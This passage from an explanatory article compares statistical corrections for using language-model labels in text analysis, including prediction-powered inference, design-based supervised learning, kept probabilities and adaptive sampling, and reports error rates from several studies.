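Yeste and Rosso tested these corrections on their collection of manifestos and news articles, using 523 annotated documents to correct the estimates and a separate set to evaluate them. The next table gives each method's average error in percentage points and the share it detected of the 126 language differences that were significant in the experts' labels.

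| Estimate | Error, manifestos against news | Error, between languages | Clear language differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts with prevalence-matched thresholds | 0.62 | 1.29 | 49% |
| Adjusted counts | 3.69 | 3.02 | 37% |
| Adjusted counts, error rates by group | 1.71 | 3.43 | 10% |
| Slope correction | 0.74 | 1.54 | 50% |
| Annotated documents alone | 0.98 | 1.34 | 74% |
| Prediction-powered inference on counts | 0.66 | 1.00 | 68% |
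| Prediction-powered inference on calibrated averages | 0.76 | 0.94 | 86% |
| Probabilities recalibrated in each group | 0.74 | 0.90 | 86% |

Adjusted counts did badly for the same reason as in the two-city example. Extra false alarms had already kept the raw differences between manifestos and news at about the right size, so dividing by tpr − fpr made them 2.6 to 3.9 times as large, depending on the version. For "Universalism: concern", a difference of 10.2 points became 30.4.

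The inflated estimates did not produce false findings, because their intervals widened even more. These estimates confirmed only 4 of the 9 significant differences between manifestos and news, compared with 7 for the uncorrected counts. Measuring the error rates separately in each genre removed the inflation on average but left the estimates too noisy to confirm any of the 9.

Slope correction restored the average size of the language differences, raising the slope from 0.58 to 0.90. It lowered the average error of the clear differences from 2.25 to 1.83 points, but raised the average error over all language pairs. Dividing by a slope below 1 enlarges the noise in small differences along with any real signal. The slope also has to come from comparisons of the same kind. When Yeste and Rosso divided the differences between manifestos and news by the slope for languages, the results were about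 48% too large.

Correcting each language with its own annotated documents gave the most accurate language comparisons. This detected 86% of the clear differences, compared with 49% for counts, and reduced the error in a language's total number of value mentions from 16.5% to about 4%. Some of the improvement may reflect the habits of each language's annotation team, because the correction fits those habits as well as the classifier's errors.

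Reaching 86% took about 58 annotated documents per language, or roughly 1,650 sentences. With about 22 documents per language, prediction-powered inference was as accurate as counts overall and detected 60% of the clear differences, compared with 51% for counts. With about 6, it did worse than counts. Slope correction is more practical with so few documents, because the estimated slope for languages stayed near 0.6 even with 25 documents in total. Overall totals also need less annotation. Thresholds set on 50 documents typically got the total within 4.4%.

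None of the corrections was enough to fix the estimates from Gemma-2-9B's labels. Adjusted counts brought the fine-tuned version's total within 10% of the experts' total, but its estimated differences between manifestos and news were still further from the true differences than those from the supervised classifier's uncorrected counts.

### Why not use the human labels alone?

Anyone with enough human labels to correct a model could report results from those labels alone. In Yeste and Rosso's test, this would have been a reasonable choice for some purposes. The annotated documents alone detected 74% of the clear language differences, far more than the classifier's counts did. Prediction-powered inference based on counts detected 68%, although its average error was smaller than that of the annotated documents alone. The best corrections detected 86% and reduced the average error from 1.34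 points to between 0.90 and 0.94, so the classifier added information.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to estimate the benefit in advance. If the unlabelled collection is much larger than the labelled sample, the model reduces the number of human labels needed by about R², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. For yes-or-no labels, their formulas reduce to

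R² = π(1 − π)(tpr − fpr)² / [r(1 − r)]

where π is the true share and r is the share the model reports.

With equal error rates in the two cities, R² is 0.48 for city A and 0.43 for city B. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference, a researcher would need about 290 human labels per city without the model and about 157 with it.

Using the model can also save almost no human labels. In the learning-style study, GPT-4o's zero-shot "Intuitive" label had a tpr of 0.28 and an fpr of 0.16, so R² is about 0.02, and using the model would save about 2% of the human labels. The saving is also smaller for rare categories. With a prevalence of 2%, a tpr of 0.8 and an fpr of 0.05, R² is only 0.18, because most of the flagged texts are false positives.

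A model this weak can even do harm. The plain form of prediction-powered inference gives the model's labels full weight, and with GPT-4o's error rates a researcher would need about 56% more human labels than without the model. A tuned version avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average model label over unlabelled texts − average model label over hand-labelled texts)

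Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best weight for GPT-4o's label is about 0.15. The saving of R² that Chen and colleagues refer to requires the best weight, which a researcher has to estimate from the labelled sample.

### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for a choice of model or prompt that leads a researcher to a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose. They collected 13 million labels for their 37 tasks and tested each of their 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the reference labels and once with a model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels missed a significant difference, produced one that the reference labels didn't show, or reversed the direction of a difference.

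GPT-4o and the best open models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The smallest models did so 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. Missed differences were the most common error. False findings occurred in 26% to 33% of the cases where the reference labels showed no difference, depending on the model.

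Errors were most frequent for borderline results, at nearly 70%, but they also occurred in clear ones. A dishonest researcher could easily have obtained a false finding by choosing which model and prompt to report. In 94% of cases where the reference labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of true differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the wrong direction.

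The same study compared ways to use between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones barely helped, as 30% to 38% of the comparisons without a true difference were still statistically significant. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a rate of around 10%. With the same number of human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced this rate to about the intended 5%. This method is related to design-based supervised learning, but selects more of the texts the model is likely to get wrong for human labeling. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false findings substantially.

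But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than analyses that simply mixed the two kinds of labels, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this is unavoidable, because a sample of 100 human labels gives only about 50 per group. Even with a fairly good model, detecting the 10-point difference between the two cities would require three times as many. The uncorrected analysis detects more real differences because it treats thousands of imperfect labels as correct, which also leads to its many false findings.

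With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Many of the collections were small, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the savings that Chen and colleagues calculate. In some of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, the hand-labelled texts made up as much as 70% of the data. If n texts have human labels and N don't, the saving is R² × N/(n + N), so the model can provide less than a third of its full benefit at 70%, but nearly all of it in a collection of a million posts. The corrections also have to estimate how much to rely on the model's labels, which is difficult with few human labels.

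### Keeping the probabilities

A hard label discards information that could make the correction more precise. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026), Wang and Li used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to test how much this matters. They asked each model, without examples, to state a probability for every category in its reply, so the approach also works with services that return only text. They took the most probable category as the hard label, so the probabilities and the hard label came from the same answer.

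The test used 3,575 news sentences labelled as factual, opinionated or mixed, 2,974 comments labelled for hate speech, and 4,271 protest events labelled by type. Wang and Li estimated how the categories varied between groups, such as left-wing and centrist news outlets, or Twitter and Reddit. For each dataset, they drew a limited sample of human labels 2,000 times and measured how far the resulting estimates were from those based on all the human labels.

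Probabilities did better than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset when a correction was applied, but in only five without one. With a correction, they reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% under plain prediction-powered inference and by 0.6% to 4% under design-based supervised learning. The improvement is smaller under design-based supervised learning because that method already uses the human labels to learn how to interpret each hard label. At the smaller sample sizes, keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and 7% to 11% for protest events. For hate speech, the reduction with 150 labelled comments ranged from nothing for Luna to about 6% for Sonnet 5.

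The probabilities help because they separate texts that share a hard label. Five people had labelled each news sentence, and when a model gave "factual" or "opinion" a higher probability, more of the five tended to have chosen that label. This pattern did not appear for "mixed", so the probabilities don't always provide extra information.

Whether adding a model's labels improves on human labels alone depends on the correction method. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities was more accurate than human labels alone in all nine combinations, a gain equivalent to roughly 15% to 38% of the labels. Plain prediction-powered inference with hard labels was less accurate than human labels alone for all three models on both hate speech and protest events.

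Correcting the labels didn't always reduce the total error either. For protest events, the uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth with all three models, because with 450 human labels the correction added more noise than it removed bias. But a researcher couldn't have known this beforehand, and for news sentences, correction reduced the error of Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3. Uncorrected estimates also come with no valid measure of how wrong they might be.

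### Which texts and whose labels

How human labels are divided between groups matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a researcher can collect 200 labels and one group makes up 5% of the collection. A simple random sample would contain about 190 texts from the larger group and 10 from the smaller one, and almost all the uncertainty in the estimated difference would come from those 10 texts. If the model's errors vary equally in both groups, splitting the labels evenly makes the estimate more than twice as precise.

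*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, from March 2026, tested a way to adjust the allocation automatically. The groups here are groups of annotators, since older and younger people may judge the same comment differently, and the method estimates the average rating each group would give. It starts with a random batch of human ratings and uses them to learn to predict the model's error from the annotator's age, gender and education. It then collects more ratings where the predicted error is large, and weights them to correct for the uneven selection.

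With GPT-5.2 and 200 human ratings, the method collected somewhat more from people aged 50 and over, the group whose ratings the model predicted worst. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Task and method | Ratings from people aged 50+ | Error, aged 50+ | Average error, all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, random sampling | 9.2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Politeness, adaptive sampling | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
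| Offensiveness, random sampling | 21.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Offensiveness, adaptive sampling | 25.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Adaptive sampling slightly improved the estimate for the oldest group but increased the average error across age groups. For offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, so a comparison between young and old could easily have become less accurate. The small improvement for the oldest group on that task may be due to chance, as the figures come from 20 trials. In simulations, the method needed a human-labeling budget of at least 20% to beat random sampling, because it first has to estimate where the model makes errors. Correcting the labels at all made a much larger difference than the choice of sampling method. GPT-5.2's uncorrected offensiveness ratings were off by 14 to 20 points on average, depending on the prompt.

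All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, although annotators make mistakes and disagree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, July 2026) proposes a two-stage correction. Two ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert decides the label for a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's.

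In one simulated scenario with 50,000 texts, the coders would label about 5,000 and the expert about 1,250. The expert can concentrate on texts where the coders disagree, but must also check some where they agree, since both coders can make the same mistake. In tests on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia discussions, the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than when the model was corrected with the expert's labels alone. Achieving the same improvement without the coders would take roughly 23% to 45% more expert labels. This improvement depends on the coders' labels containing useful information, and the method assumes that the expert is right. If the expert's instructions omit part of the concept, as the codebook did in Halterman and Keith's simulation of protests, the corrected results will omit it too.
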